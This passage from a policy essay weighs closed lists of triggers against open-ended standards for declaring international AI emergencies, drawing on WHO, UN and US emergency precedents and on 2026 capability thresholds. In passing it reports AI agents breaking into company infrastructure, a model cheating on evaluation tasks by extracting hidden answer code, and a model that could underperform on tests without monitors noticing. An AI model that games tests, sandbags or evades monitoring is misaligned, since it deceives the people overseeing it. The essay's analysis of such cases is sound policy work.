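A defender of closed lists can reply that none of these breaches was an international emergency, so a list that produced no declaration would have worked correctly. This is largely correct. There were no reported injuries, no essential service is known to have stopped, and the companies did not need several governments to help them regain control. Albanese called the Medicare breach "obviously unacceptable", but one country may still be able to deal with an unacceptable breach. If an international body had declared an emergency, most governments would have had very little to do.

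But a list that gives the right answer here can fail in a slightly worse case. Suppose the agents had hidden malicious code in several of Hugging Face's most popular models. Developers in dozens of countries might have downloaded those models within days and built them into their products. Under SB 53's entries on harm, nothing would have qualified until someone was injured or the damage passed a billion dollars. The EU definition would also have applied only after serious harm had happened. Truby's standard could have applied as soon as someone discovered the code, if no country could have traced and removed it alone.

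A list could fix this problem by including an entry for "unauthorised changes by an AI system to software that organisations in many countries use", without requiring that anyone has yet suffered harm. The drafters would have to think of that entry beforehand, but that should not be hard after July 2026.

The reply also applies only to declarations, but the most useful event in July was a warning. Within three days of OpenAI disclosing its role in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic had found three breaches it had missed, one dating back to April. If OpenAI had shared what its staff saw in May, Anthropic might have checked its own tests two months earlier. A list that required companies to share such warnings would have been useful even if it never led to a declaration.

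The case for staying silent was also much less clear between 16 and 20 July. Hugging Face had announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into its infrastructure, and the company did not know who was running the system or which model it used. It had removed the attacker from its network, but nobody could rule out that the same attacker was inside other companies' networks. In fact, on 19 July, agents gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. An official with the power to act on a *potential* need for coordination could have justified calling governments together that week, although the meeting would have turned out to be unnecessary.

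## Does a list remove judgement from the decision?

Calling governments together that week would have depended on one official's judgement, which is what supporters of a closed list want to avoid. If states name the triggers in advance, the official should only have to check whether one of them has occurred. A laboratory can check for smallpox. For AI, the closest thing to a list of triggers in regular use is the capability thresholds in companies' if-then commitments, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both had to decide whether new models had crossed theirs.

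### Astra and the "Critical" threshold

Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model's hacking ability is "Critical" if the model meets either of these conditions:

- without human intervention, it can find and build working zero-day exploits, from minor to severe, in "many hardened real-world critical systems";
- from only a general goal, it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets".

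A zero-day exploit is an attack that uses a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about. Hardened systems have extra protection against attack.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached this level. It had come to that view the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it still called its evidence "preliminary". On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra met the threshold. OpenAI made this determination itself, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported.

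The evidence came from two benchmarks and from expert testing. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported before. Experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It broke out of the browser and ran commands on the underlying computer, and it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control of the operating system.

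None of these results directly shows that Astra met the threshold. A perfect score on known flaws does not prove that a model can find unknown ones. The experts' results are more relevant, but the announcement describes only one browser and one operating system. It does not explain why those count as "many" critical systems, or which of the two conditions Astra met. OpenAI may well have been right, since these abilities are alarming. But a more cautious evaluator could have made the same finding on 7 August, and a more sceptical one could have asked for attacks on more systems first.

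A treaty with the same wording would also have to specify whether to judge a model with or without its safeguards. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September because it believed the safeguards had reduced the risk enough. Under a trigger based on capability alone, the release would still have coincided with an international emergency.

### CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons leave even more to judgement. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a safety report from July, defines them. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it, with the potential for catastrophic damage. A model reaches CB-2, which covers new weapons, if it can replace one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

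In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It was not treated as having CB-2 capabilities mainly because it differed only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and still had several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying when it assessed Mythos. The decision about Opus 5.5 therefore rested partly on Anthropic's earlier judgement about Mythos.

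A company can "treat" a model as having CB-1 capabilities without finding that it has them. The July report says it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether any model passes CB-1, so Anthropic assumes that its stronger models do and adds safeguards. It adds that whether a model actually passes matters less once the safeguards are in place. This is a sensible way for a company to deal with doubt, because a wrong assumption leads to some unnecessary protection. A wrong assumption by an international body would have more serious consequences if it meant declaring an emergency.

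### One model, three scores

A numerical threshold should leave less room for argument. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

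Sol cheated more than any other public model METR had evaluated in the same way. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the result in three ways. Suppose a treaty made a time horizon of 40 hours a trigger:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% confidence interval | 40-hour trigger |
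|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Not met |
| Discard the attempts | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Met |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Met |

The model and its answers are the same in every row, so the scoring method determines whether there is a trigger. The treaty would also need to specify which figure counts. If states cautiously used the upper end of the interval, Sol would have reached 40 hours even under METR's usual method.

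States could settle how to score cheating by writing METR's usual method, which counts it as failure, into the treaty. A model that cheated on tasks it could have solved honestly would then get a lower score, so a very capable model might stay below the trigger partly because it cheated so often. Counting cheating as success can overstate a model's ability, since finding the answer to a week-long task is not the same as being able to do a week's work. Under either rule, someone would still have to decide which attempts were cheating.

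METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other test results that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models in software and research tasks. Without a reliable number, the experts used their overall judgement, as they would have under an open-ended standard.

### How consistently do health officials apply Annex 2?

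Annex 2 combines a list of diseases with four general questions, so it offers some evidence of how much a written test can do to make officials agree. Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues, in *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?* (2011), asked the national offices that deal with WHO to apply it to ten fictitious events. Between November 2009 and January 2010, 142 of the 193 invited offices completed the survey. For each event, officials answered the four questions, then decided whether the Regulations required their country to notify WHO. Seven outside experts judged the same events, and the researchers accepted an answer as correct if at least five experts agreed on it.

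The median rate of agreement among officials was 78%. For the six events that most of them considered notifiable, between 76% and 91% agreed. For the other four, agreement was between 54% and 60%, close to an even split. The typical official identified four of the five events that the experts wanted notified, but rejected only two of the four that the experts did not want notified.

Many disagreements were about what ordinary words meant. One event involved infections with a bacterium that no antibiotic could treat. Most officials considered this serious, so the decision depended on whether it was also "unusual or unexpected" at a time when resistance to antibiotics was growing. Officials also disagreed about whether a moderate rise in dengue cases was serious.

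Officials did not always follow the mechanical part of the test either. Two "yes" answers are supposed to require notification, but 64% of the offices broke this rule at least once. This seems to have made them more accurate, because the rule was too easy to satisfy. If they had followed it strictly, the typical official would have correctly rejected only one of the four events instead of two, without getting significantly better at identifying the events that mattered.

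The survey probably makes the instrument look more consistent than it is in practice. Every official surveyed had the same short, fixed description of each event, whereas officials assessing a real event have different information and may come under political pressure. WHO also paid for the study and employed two of its authors.

### Were listed diseases easier to judge?

The survey can't show whether a list removes judgement, because only one of the ten events, a case of wild polio, was on the always-notify list. Agreement on polio was somewhere between 76% and 91%, so at least 9% of officials did not give the answer that the Regulations make automatic. They had to answer the four questions even for polio, which may have confused some of them. Agreement was in the same range for five unlisted events, including drinking water heavily contaminated with arsenic and a pneumonia that killed health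 workers. Dengue, which is on the list of diseases that officials must assess, was one of the events that divided them. How obvious the danger was seems to have mattered more than whether the disease was listed.

Other studies suggest that lists do help, although they did not measure consistency of judgement directly. In 2009, more than 90% of the American jurisdictions covered by *Capacity of Public Health Surveillance to Comply with Revised International Health Regulations* required reports of the four always-notify diseases within 24 hours. But to assess the risk of unusual events, about 28% used their own state's procedure, 25% used WHO's, and the rest used another one or weren't sure. *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations* (Anema, Druyts and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 133 national offices and found that 88% considered Annex 2 fully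 relevant to smallpox, but only 45% to chemical contamination. About half wanted numerical thresholds for individual diseases.

Nobody appears to have repeated the survey by Haustein and colleagues. The closest later test is *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012). One investigator applied Annex 2 to 175 real disease events, using only what was known at the time, and three experts then judged with hindsight which events had been of international concern. Annex 2 flagged 44 of the 46 events that the experts judged to be of international concern, and 80 of the 129 that they judged not to be.

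The investigator's answers matched the experts' answers in hindsight 96% of the time on travel and trade restrictions and 81% on international spread, but 58% on whether an event was unusual and only 50% on whether it was serious. This suggests that drafters should prefer questions about observable facts to questions about how serious an event is. In the earlier survey, however, the risk of international spread was the question that most often split officials almost evenly. It is easier to establish that a disease has crossed a border than to predict that it will, and the same would be true of an AI failure.

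### Thresholds that become outdated

Even a clear threshold can stop distinguishing emergencies from normal conditions as AI models improve. OpenAI released its first model with "High" hacking ability in February 2026, and by September it had one at "Critical". Anthropic was already treating Sonnet 4.6, a model less capable than Opus 5, as having CB-1 capabilities. If CB-1 had been an emergency trigger, each of these models would have met it. Governments would have either been in a permanent emergency or learned to ignore repeated declarations.

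Raising a threshold solves this but creates another problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updates to the company's thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new weapons. The weapons threshold used to cover models that could significantly help people develop such weapons. It now covers only models that can replace very scarce experts, which is harder to reach. The new wording may describe the danger better, but it also makes it easier for Anthropic to conclude that a model is below the threshold. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which consideration mattered more.

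Thresholds can also become too high. If developers find more efficient training methods, a model below SB 53's threshold for computing operations could be as dangerous as one above it is today.

The tests stop being useful even faster than the thresholds. Once Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, the test could not measure how much better the next model was. METR's tasks could not reliably measure anything close to 270 hours. If a treaty named a particular test, someone would need the power to replace it, and that person could make a trigger easier or harder to reach without changing the list's wording.

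### Stopping just short

Companies that know where a threshold is can also try to stay below it. If a developer did this by limiting its model's hacking ability, the list would have made the world safer. But a developer could also lower the measurement without reducing the danger, for instance by testing a model late, giving it poor tools during the test or leaving out the most demanding tests. Anthropic sometimes omits trials of how much a model helps people when the model is not more advanced than its predecessors, because the results are unlikely to change the assessment. That is reasonable today, but other companies might use the same justification to avoid testing if a bad result could lead to an international emergency.

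Outside testing only partly solves this. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR did not change its conclusions as a result. But it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

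A model may also perform below its real ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, when testers pushed it to, could deliberately do badly in evaluations without the company's monitors detecting it. The report shows no sign of Astra doing this unprompted in ordinary use, but a low score is weaker evidence of safety if a developer could instruct its model to fail.

So far, OpenAI and Anthropic have tended to err in the other direction. OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical before it was sure, and Anthropic assumes that models have reached CB-1 when it can't tell. But both companies chose the consequences themselves, and they might be less forthcoming if the consequence were an emergency declaration that named their product.

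Governments have faced a similar temptation in health. In *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*, 5% of respondents said they had at some point decided not to notify WHO of a possible PHEIC. Some gave ordinary reasons, such as a purely local outbreak, but one answered "maybe fear of its impact". People rarely admit to this, so the true share may be higher. Anema and colleagues found that 18% of offices worried that telling WHO early could lead to unnecessary restrictions on trade or travel.

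Although an open-ended standard would not address concealment, it would make it harder to avoid a declaration by staying just below a numerical threshold, because the decision-maker could treat an obvious attempt to do so as a reason for concern.

### A narrower argument

Supporters of a list can accept all this and still argue that a list narrows the dispute to a question that people can check. In the dispute over Sol, for example, anyone who reads METR's account can see that the answer depends on how to treat cheating, and can say which treatment they prefer and why. Two governments arguing over whether Sol was an "extraordinary" danger might not have discovered what they disagreed about. A government that doubted OpenAI's finding about Astra could ask to see attacks on three more hardened systems. Governments may still disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, as Mengesha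 and colleagues warned, but a laboratory can at least help them resolve that disagreement.

The reply is strongest for entries about events, such as the theft of a model's weights. It is weaker for entries about capabilities, because the question evaluators can check may not be the important one. Even if they agreed that a model's time horizon was 41 hours, it would still be unclear why 41 hours should count as an emergency when 39 does not.

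States could make many of the awkward choices before they had a particular model in mind, including who runs a test and with what tools, whether safeguards are on, how to score cheating and how much uncertainty is acceptable. They would also need a rule for uncertain cases. For 25 days, OpenAI could neither confirm nor rule out that Astra had crossed the threshold. The rule could require a positive finding for a declaration, but oblige a company to share its evidence and admit outside testers whenever a crossing cannot be ruled out. OpenAI promised on 7 August to work with government agencies and safety organisations on testing Astra. Such a rule would have made cooperation compulsory, and an international body could have started forming its own view more than three weeks before OpenAI announced its conclusion.

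## Do open-ended standards expand or become politicised?

People who accept that lists require judgement may still trust officials less with an open-ended standard. One worry is mandate creep, in which officials gradually extend a power to subjects that states never meant it to cover. Declaring an AI emergency because chatbots were replacing office workers might be an example. The other is politicised declaration, in which officials declare an emergency, or refuse to, for reasons outside the criteria, such as pressure from the home government of the company that built the model. This could happen even on a subject the power was meant to cover.

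Several existing powers have been in use long enough to test both worries, including WHO's.

### Nine viruses

WHO had declared nine PHEICs by early December 2026:

| Declared | Event | Cause | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2009 | Swine flu pandemic | H1N1 influenza virus | August 2010 |
| 5 May 2014 | International spread of polio | Poliovirus | Still in force |
| 8 August 2014 | Ebola in West Africa | Ebola virus | March 2016 |
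| 1 February 2016 | Clusters of microcephaly and other neurological disorders | Zika virus (only suspected at the time) | November 2016 |
| 17 July 2019 | Ebola in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) | Ebola virus | June 2020 |
| 30 January 2020 | COVID-19 | SARS-CoV-2 | May 2023 |
| 23 July 2022 | Mpox in many countries | Monkeypox virus | May 2023 |
| 14 August 2024 | Mpox in parts of Africa | New variant of the monkeypox virus | September 2025 |
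| 17 May 2026 | Ebola in the DRC and Uganda | Bundibugyo virus | Still in force |

All nine emergencies involved viruses, as *Which Virus Will Cause the Next Pandemic?* noted of the first seven. WHO did not convene an Emergency Committee over the use of chemical weapons in Syria or the Fukushima nuclear accident, possibly because other international bodies were responsible for those subjects. Still, officials have never used the standard outside infectious disease, even though it covers hazards of any origin.

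Of the emergencies in the table, polio comes closest to mandate creep. It has lasted more than twelve years, often with few cases, and WHO uses it to support a long campaign to eradicate the disease. The purpose is worthy, but it stretches the ordinary meaning of "emergency".

The Zika declaration is a useful precedent for acting on suspicion. WHO declared an emergency over clusters of babies born with unusually small heads about two months before scientists reached a consensus that the virus was responsible.

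WHO has also decided against declaring an emergency for many outbreaks. Its committees repeatedly advised against declaring one for Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), which reached more than 24 countries, and in 2016 they advised against one for yellow fever in Angola and the DRC. They initially gave the same advice for COVID-19 and the 2022 mpox outbreak. The most controversial refusals concerned Ebola.

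### A year of Ebola in the DRC

- **1 August 2018:** The DRC notified WHO of an outbreak in the east of the country, where armed groups were active.
- **17 October 2018:** There were 216 confirmed cases and 139 deaths, according to Medical Brief. The Emergency Committee advised that WHO should not declare a PHEIC "at this time".
- **12 April 2019:** The committee advised against a declaration again, because it saw "no added benefit".
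- **14 June 2019:** The virus had reached Uganda and killed more than 1,400 people. The committee still advised against a declaration.
- **14 July 2019:** Health officials confirmed a case in Goma, a city of almost two million people on the border with Rwanda.
- **17 July 2019:** WHO declared a PHEIC. By the day before, there had been 2,522 confirmed and probable cases and 1,698 deaths, according to *Ebola Public Health Emergency of International Concern* (2019).

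Earlier committees that advised against a declaration had written that the event did not meet the conditions. The October and April statements instead addressed whether WHO *should* declare an emergency and whether doing so would help, neither of which is part of the definition. Opinio Juris' *The Declaration of a Public Health Emergency of International Concern* (2020) argues that the Regulations let the committee consider only the legal criteria when it advises on whether an event is a PHEIC.

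In June the committee did conclude that the outbreak failed to meet all the criteria, but its reasons were similar. It accepted that the event was extraordinary and might spread abroad, but thought that formal recommendations would not improve the response. Members also worried that a declaration would lead other countries to restrict travel and trade, which would damage the DRC's economy. The relevant criterion is whether an event may need a coordinated response, not whether a declaration would improve the one already under way.

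The committee's worry was reasonable as policy, because dozens of governments had imposed travel restrictions beyond WHO's advice during the West African epidemic. The Regulations tell the Director-General to assess the risk of "interference with international traffic". That phrase more naturally refers to disruption from the event than to disruption from declaring it an emergency, though a defender of the committee could cite it.

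WHO faced pressure both for and against declaring an emergency. Britain's development minister, Rory Stewart, called for a declaration after visiting the DRC in July. When WHO declared the emergency, the Congolese health minister said he hoped the decision was not the result of pressure from organisations that wanted to raise money. WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, had said that fundraising would be an inappropriate reason to declare an emergency.

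A commentary in *The Lancet*, summarised by Medical Brief, complained that the process often appears "more political than technical". There is no good evidence that any government dictated the Ebola refusals, and the committee seems to have been trying to protect the DRC. But outsiders could not easily tell whether the committee was protecting the DRC or yielding to political pressure. A committee that considers the economic effects of a declaration might give much the same reasons for protecting a poor country from travel bans as for protecting a powerful one from embarrassment.

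The African Union's health agency, Africa CDC, is more open about such considerations. When it declared a continental emergency over mpox in 2024, its advisers reportedly considered socio-economic implications, public concern and "political considerations" alongside the severity of the disease. But *From PHEIC to PHECs* notes that the agency has not disclosed how the advisers weighted these criteria or reached their decision. Listing political considerations is more honest than hiding them, but outsiders still can't tell how much they mattered.

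### The same words in 2026

In May 2026 WHO declared another Ebola emergency in the DRC, and this time it moved much faster. The DRC had only eight confirmed cases and Uganda had two, though officials suspected hundreds more. According to WHO (2026), Tedros was the first Director-General to declare an emergency before convening a committee.

WHO's published reasons, in *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), address each part of the definition in turn. They mention the two cases in Uganda's capital, deaths among health workers and signs that the outbreak was much larger than the official count. They do not discuss whether a declaration would bring any "added benefit". WHO separately addressed the danger of travel bans by advising countries not to close their borders or restrict trade.

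By 17 November, the DRC had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). The early declaration did not contain the virus, but the size of the outbreak shows that it was not a false alarm.

A critic of open-ended standards could reasonably ask why WHO declared an emergency over ten confirmed cases in 2026 but not over 216 in 2018. Part of the reason is that in 2026 the virus had already reached a foreign capital and there was no approved vaccine or treatment for the Bundibugyo strain, whereas responders in 2018 had an experimental vaccine for theirs. Another part is probably that WHO had become readier to declare emergencies after criticism of its earlier delays. Researchers who analysed 101 committee statements found that committees had applied the criteria inconsistently, although the committees' explanations have become more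 detailed since COVID-19.

This is an argument for copying the format of the 2026 decision as well as the PHEIC wording. The rules could require an AI official to publish a finding on each criterion first, then explain separately what governments should do. An official who thought that naming a company would cause panic could then adjust the recommendations without changing the finding.

### Refusing can be political too

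WHO's record contains better evidence of officials withholding an emergency declaration to please someone than of officials making one for that reason. People who worry about politicised declarations usually have the second case in mind.

Ebola had been spreading between countries in West Africa for more than four months when WHO declared an emergency in August 2014. Internal documents published by the Associated Press in 2015 show that WHO officials had considered declaring one in June. They worried that a declaration could anger the affected governments, hurt their economies or interfere with the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca, concerns that had little to do with whether the outbreak met the criteria.

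Hoffman and Silverberg (2018) compared the responses to H1N1, Ebola and Zika and suggested that WHO acts faster when an outbreak infects Americans. Three outbreaks are too few to establish this, but if it is true, not declaring an emergency can be as biased as declaring one. An AI emergency might likewise be declared later if the failure began in Lagos than if the same failure began in San Francisco.

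The COVID-19 committee is a less clear case. Opinio Juris recounts that its vote on 22 January 2020 was tied, the first known tie in such a committee. It supported a declaration eight days later. Some critics suspected deference to China, but honest disagreement about thin evidence could also produce a tie. *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* (Jee 2020), a committee member's account, describes one purpose of the declaration as alerting countries with weak health systems to prepare, so on this account the declaration's expected effects were a reason to make it.

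Supporters of a closed list could point out that WHO would have had to declare an emergency months earlier in 2014 if "Ebola in two or more countries" had been an automatic trigger. But officials can also avoid a trigger by delaying confirmation that it has occurred, especially if the affected government controls the tests.

### Is climate change a PHEIC?

Medical journals made the clearest attempt to apply the PHEIC standard to a new subject. In 2023 the editorial *Time to treat the climate and nature crisis as one* called on WHO to declare the combined climate and nature crisis a global health emergency by its May 2024 assembly. Editors of about 300 journals backed the call, according to the UK Health Alliance's *WHO adopts resolution stating climate change is a major threat*.

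The editorial relies on a common paraphrase of the PHEIC criteria, in which an emergency must be "serious, sudden, unusual or unexpected", have health implications beyond one country and may need immediate international action. It concedes that climate change is neither sudden nor unexpected, but argues that it is serious and unusual. This argument works only if the paraphrase's "or" means that any one of the adjectives is enough. The argument also leaves out the legal definition's requirement of an "event" that threatens other states through the "international spread of disease".

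WHO did not make the declaration. Instead, its member states adopted *Climate change and health* (2024), a World Health Assembly resolution that recognised climate change as a major threat to global public health. The resolution was a political success for campaigners, but it did not use the emergency power.

On 17 May 2026, the day WHO declared the Ebola emergency, the Pan-European Commission on Climate and Health repeated an earlier call for WHO to declare climate change a public health emergency of international concern. WHO's regional director for Europe had convened the commission, whose 13 members included former leaders and ministers. According to WHO's *Climate change is a health crisis* (2026), the commission acknowledged that the International Health Regulations were designed for time-bound epidemics, but considered this a fault in the Regulations.

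Robb Butler, the WHO regional office's special representative on climate, sympathised with the commission but said that climate change did not fit the Regulations because it was neither an epidemic nor limited in time. "They're looking for an alarm bell to press," he said in WHO's *Here we have a catastrophic event* (2026). The same page describes a PHEIC as triggering "binding obligations", which overstates its effect, since a declaration mainly leads to non-binding recommendations. People may push harder to expand an emergency power if they overestimate what it does.

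By early December 2026 WHO had not agreed to the request. The pressure for mandate creep is real and can come from respected people with a good cause, but a few words in the definition have so far been enough to prevent it. An AI standard would need similar words. Campaigners could argue that Truby's proposed definition includes mass unemployment or a gradual loss of trust in the news, and the word "event" would be the only clear obstacle. Drafters who want to exclude slow harms should require a sudden change, or at least one with an identifiable beginning.

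### Ebola as a threat to peace

The UN Security Council's main emergency category, the "threat to the peace" in Article 39 of the UN Charter, has expanded much further. The Charter does not define the phrase, and its drafters in 1945 were thinking mostly of wars between countries. The Council has since applied it to white minority rule in Rhodesia, famine and civil war in Somalia, and international terrorism.

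In September 2014 the UN Security Council extended the category of threats to international peace and security to include a disease. In Resolution 2177, it determined that the "unprecedented extent" of the Ebola outbreak in Africa was such a threat. The vote was unanimous, and about 130 states co-sponsored the text. Although no army had threatened anyone, the outbreak had some connection with peace in the usual sense, since Liberia and Sierra Leone were recovering from civil wars and the Council feared that the epidemic would undo their progress.

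The Council used this broad finding to call on countries to send help and lift border restrictions. It did not impose sanctions or authorise force. States may have accepted the new subject so readily because the finding had such modest consequences.

The Council was far less united over COVID-19. It did not adopt a resolution on the pandemic until 1 July 2020, five months after WHO declared an emergency, partly because the United States and China disagreed about whether to mention WHO. The resolution described the pandemic as likely to endanger peace and security, a weaker finding than the one on Ebola. In December 2021 Russia vetoed a draft resolution treating climate change as a security issue.

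"Threat to the peace" can cover almost anything, as long as none of the Security Council's five permanent members firmly opposes it. The veto limits how far the Council's mandate can expand, but it also makes the decision political. This would be a serious problem for AI, since the United States and China could each block a finding about their own developers.

### Cyclone Nargis and the four crimes

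Of these cases, the responsibility to protect comes closest to a closed list. The international commission that proposed it in 2001 wanted it to cover overwhelming natural disasters that a state could not or would not deal with, but in 2005 UN members limited it to genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity.

Cyclone Nargis left about 138,000 people dead or missing in Myanmar in May 2008, and the military government kept out many foreign aid workers. France's foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, suggested invoking the responsibility to protect to deliver aid without the government's consent. China and several other governments objected, and the UN Security Council did not authorise such deliveries. Myanmar agreed to admit more aid workers about three weeks after the cyclone, following diplomacy by its neighbours and a visit by the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon.

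In 2009 Ban defended the narrow reading, writing that extending the idea to natural disasters, climate change or HIV/AIDS would "stretch the concept beyond recognition or operational utility". The list had kept the mandate from expanding, although people in the flooded delta may have died waiting for help. It's hard to know how many lives an intervention would have saved, since delivering aid by force could have started a war.

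The list of four crimes was also less closed than it looked, because one of them, crimes against humanity, contains a general clause. The statute of the International Criminal Court includes "other inhumane acts of a similar character" in that category. Gareth Evans, who had co-chaired the 2001 commission, therefore had a serious legal argument when he said that deliberately denying aid to people in desperate need could amount to a crime against humanity.

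Governments can also agree that a situation is on the list and then use the resulting power for something else. In 2011 the Council authorised force to protect civilians in Libya. Russia and China later complained that NATO had used the authorisation to bring down the government, and cited Libya when opposing action on Syria. Similarly, governments could agree that a model had escaped its developer's control, which was on a list of AI triggers, but still disagree about whether other governments could use the emergency to shut down the rest of that company's business.

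Readers can also expand a list by mistake. *Which Virus Will Cause the Next Pandemic?* describes the four diseases that countries must always report under Annex 2 as "automatically a PHEIC". If health researchers can mistake a reporting list for a list of emergencies, journalists and politicians could easily do the same with an AI list. Disputed terms such as "loss of control" leave even more room for misreading.

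### Ninety American emergencies

The strongest evidence for mandate creep comes from national law. The US National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets the president declare a national emergency but does not define the term. A declaration can make more than 100 statutory powers available, including control over foreign property and military construction funds, though the president must name the laws he or she will use.

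Congress passed the National Emergencies Act to restrain presidents, after discovering that emergencies dating back to the 1930s were still in force. By late 2025, presidents had declared about 90 emergencies under the Act, and roughly half were still in effect. The oldest of these was declared in November 1979 over the hostage crisis in Iran. Most are the legal basis for sanctions on foreign governments, terrorists or criminals, which attract little controversy. Presidents declared these emergencies mainly because the sanctions law requires a declaration.

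Critics consider some of the other emergency declarations pretexts. In February 2019 President Trump declared an emergency at the Mexican border after Congress had refused him most of the money he wanted for a wall. "I didn't need to do this," he said when he announced it, explaining that he wanted to build the wall faster. His administration then redirected $3.6 billion of military construction funds to the wall. Supporters replied that illegal crossings were a real crisis and that Congress had let the president decide what counts as an emergency.

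President Biden faced a similar charge. His administration relied on the COVID-19 emergency to try to cancel student debt in 2022, the year he said the pandemic was over. The Supreme Court blocked the plan in 2023.

In April 2025 Trump declared that America's trade deficits were an emergency and used the declaration to impose tariffs on most of the world. The law he relied on requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat", but this wording did not prevent him from declaring an emergency over deficits that the country had run for about half a century. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the law does not authorise tariffs. The ruling limited what the president can do after declaring an emergency, but left it largely to him to decide whether one exists.

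An automatic deadline is a weak restraint if the person who benefits from the power can extend it alone. Under the Act, an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, which takes only a notice. Congress can end an emergency early by passing a resolution, but the president can veto it, as Trump did in 2019, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

### Why the records differ

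| Power | Decider | What it releases | Expiry | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHEIC | One official, with expert advice | Mostly non-binding recommendations | Recommendations lapse after three months unless renewed; the PHEIC itself does not | No new subjects; slow to declare some outbreaks |
| Threat to the peace | Security Council, with five vetoes | Sanctions or force, if the Council chooses | Varies by resolution | Many new subjects; blocked when a permanent member objects |
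| Responsibility to protect | Security Council, for any use of force | The same | Varies by resolution | Four crimes unchanged; disputes over interpretation and use |
| US national emergency | President | More than 100 statutory powers | One year unless the president renews | Many new subjects, some allegedly pretexts |

These four cases differ in too many ways to isolate a single cause, but the wording of the criteria does not explain the pattern well. WHO and American presidents have both applied standards that use the word "extraordinary", and only the presidents have stretched its meaning far.

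The decider's incentives seem more important. A president who declares an emergency can immediately spend money or restrict trade in ways that Congress has not separately approved, which is a reason to declare too often. The Director-General has a reason to hesitate, because a declaration brings the right to issue advice but also complaints from any country whose trade suffers.

The danger of an open-ended AI standard therefore depends on what a declaration would do. If it only let an official warn governments and call a meeting, the official would be more likely to declare too late than too often, as happened in West Africa in 2014, when officials did not want to offend anyone. If it let a government freeze a rival's models or seize its computing power, drafters should expect that government to claim emergencies too often, and a narrow list would be much more valuable.

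## Weighing missed emergencies against false alarms

A narrow list would protect companies from emergencies that a rival government invented, but officials would have to leave some real emergencies undeclared. Whether that is worth it depends on how often officials would make each kind of mistake and how much harm each would do. Nobody has measured either for AI, but a simple model can still show which quantities matter and roughly how large they must be to change the answer.

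### A thousand candidate events

Suppose an international body considers 1,000 possible AI emergencies over many years, and 100 of them are real. All numbers in this example are illustrative.

Under a closed list, officials cannot declare 30 of the 100 real emergencies because their types are not on the list. They correctly declare 63 (90%) of the other 70, so they miss 37 in total. They also mistakenly declare an emergency in 18 (2%) of the 900 events that are not emergencies.

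Under an open-ended standard, officials can declare any of the 100 emergencies. But because the criteria are vaguer, officials recognise only 80 and miss 20. They also raise false alarms over 90 of the other 900 events, or 10%.

Switching from the list to the standard therefore avoids 17 misses and adds 72 false alarms. The switch is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 4.2 times as harmful as a false alarm (72 divided by 17).

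The general version uses these symbols:

- *e* is the share of candidate events that are real emergencies, and *q* is the share of real emergencies that are not on the list.
- *hL* is the share of listed emergencies that officials recognise under the list, and *hO* is the share of all emergencies that they recognise under the standard.
- *fL* and *fO* are the shares of other events that they wrongly declare under the list and the standard.
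- *M* is the cost of a miss, and *F* is the cost of a false alarm.

The standard is cheaper when:

*e* × *M* × (*hO* − (1 − *q*) × *hL*) > (1 − *e*) × *F* × (*fO* − *fL*)

The left side is the harm avoided because the standard misses fewer emergencies, and the right side is the harm from its extra false alarms.

*M*, the cost of a miss, includes only the harm that a declaration would have prevented, so a miss may cost less than 4.2 false alarms even if the emergency kills thousands of people. Suppose an AI failure does $10 billion of damage and a declaration would have reduced that by 2%. The miss costs $200 million. If a false alarm leads banks and airlines to switch off their AI systems for two days, at a cost of $100 million, a miss costs only twice as much and the list is cheaper. If a false alarm leads only to a meeting, a miss could cost hundreds of times as much, although a declaration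 that leads only to a meeting would probably prevent less damage too.

### What changes the answer

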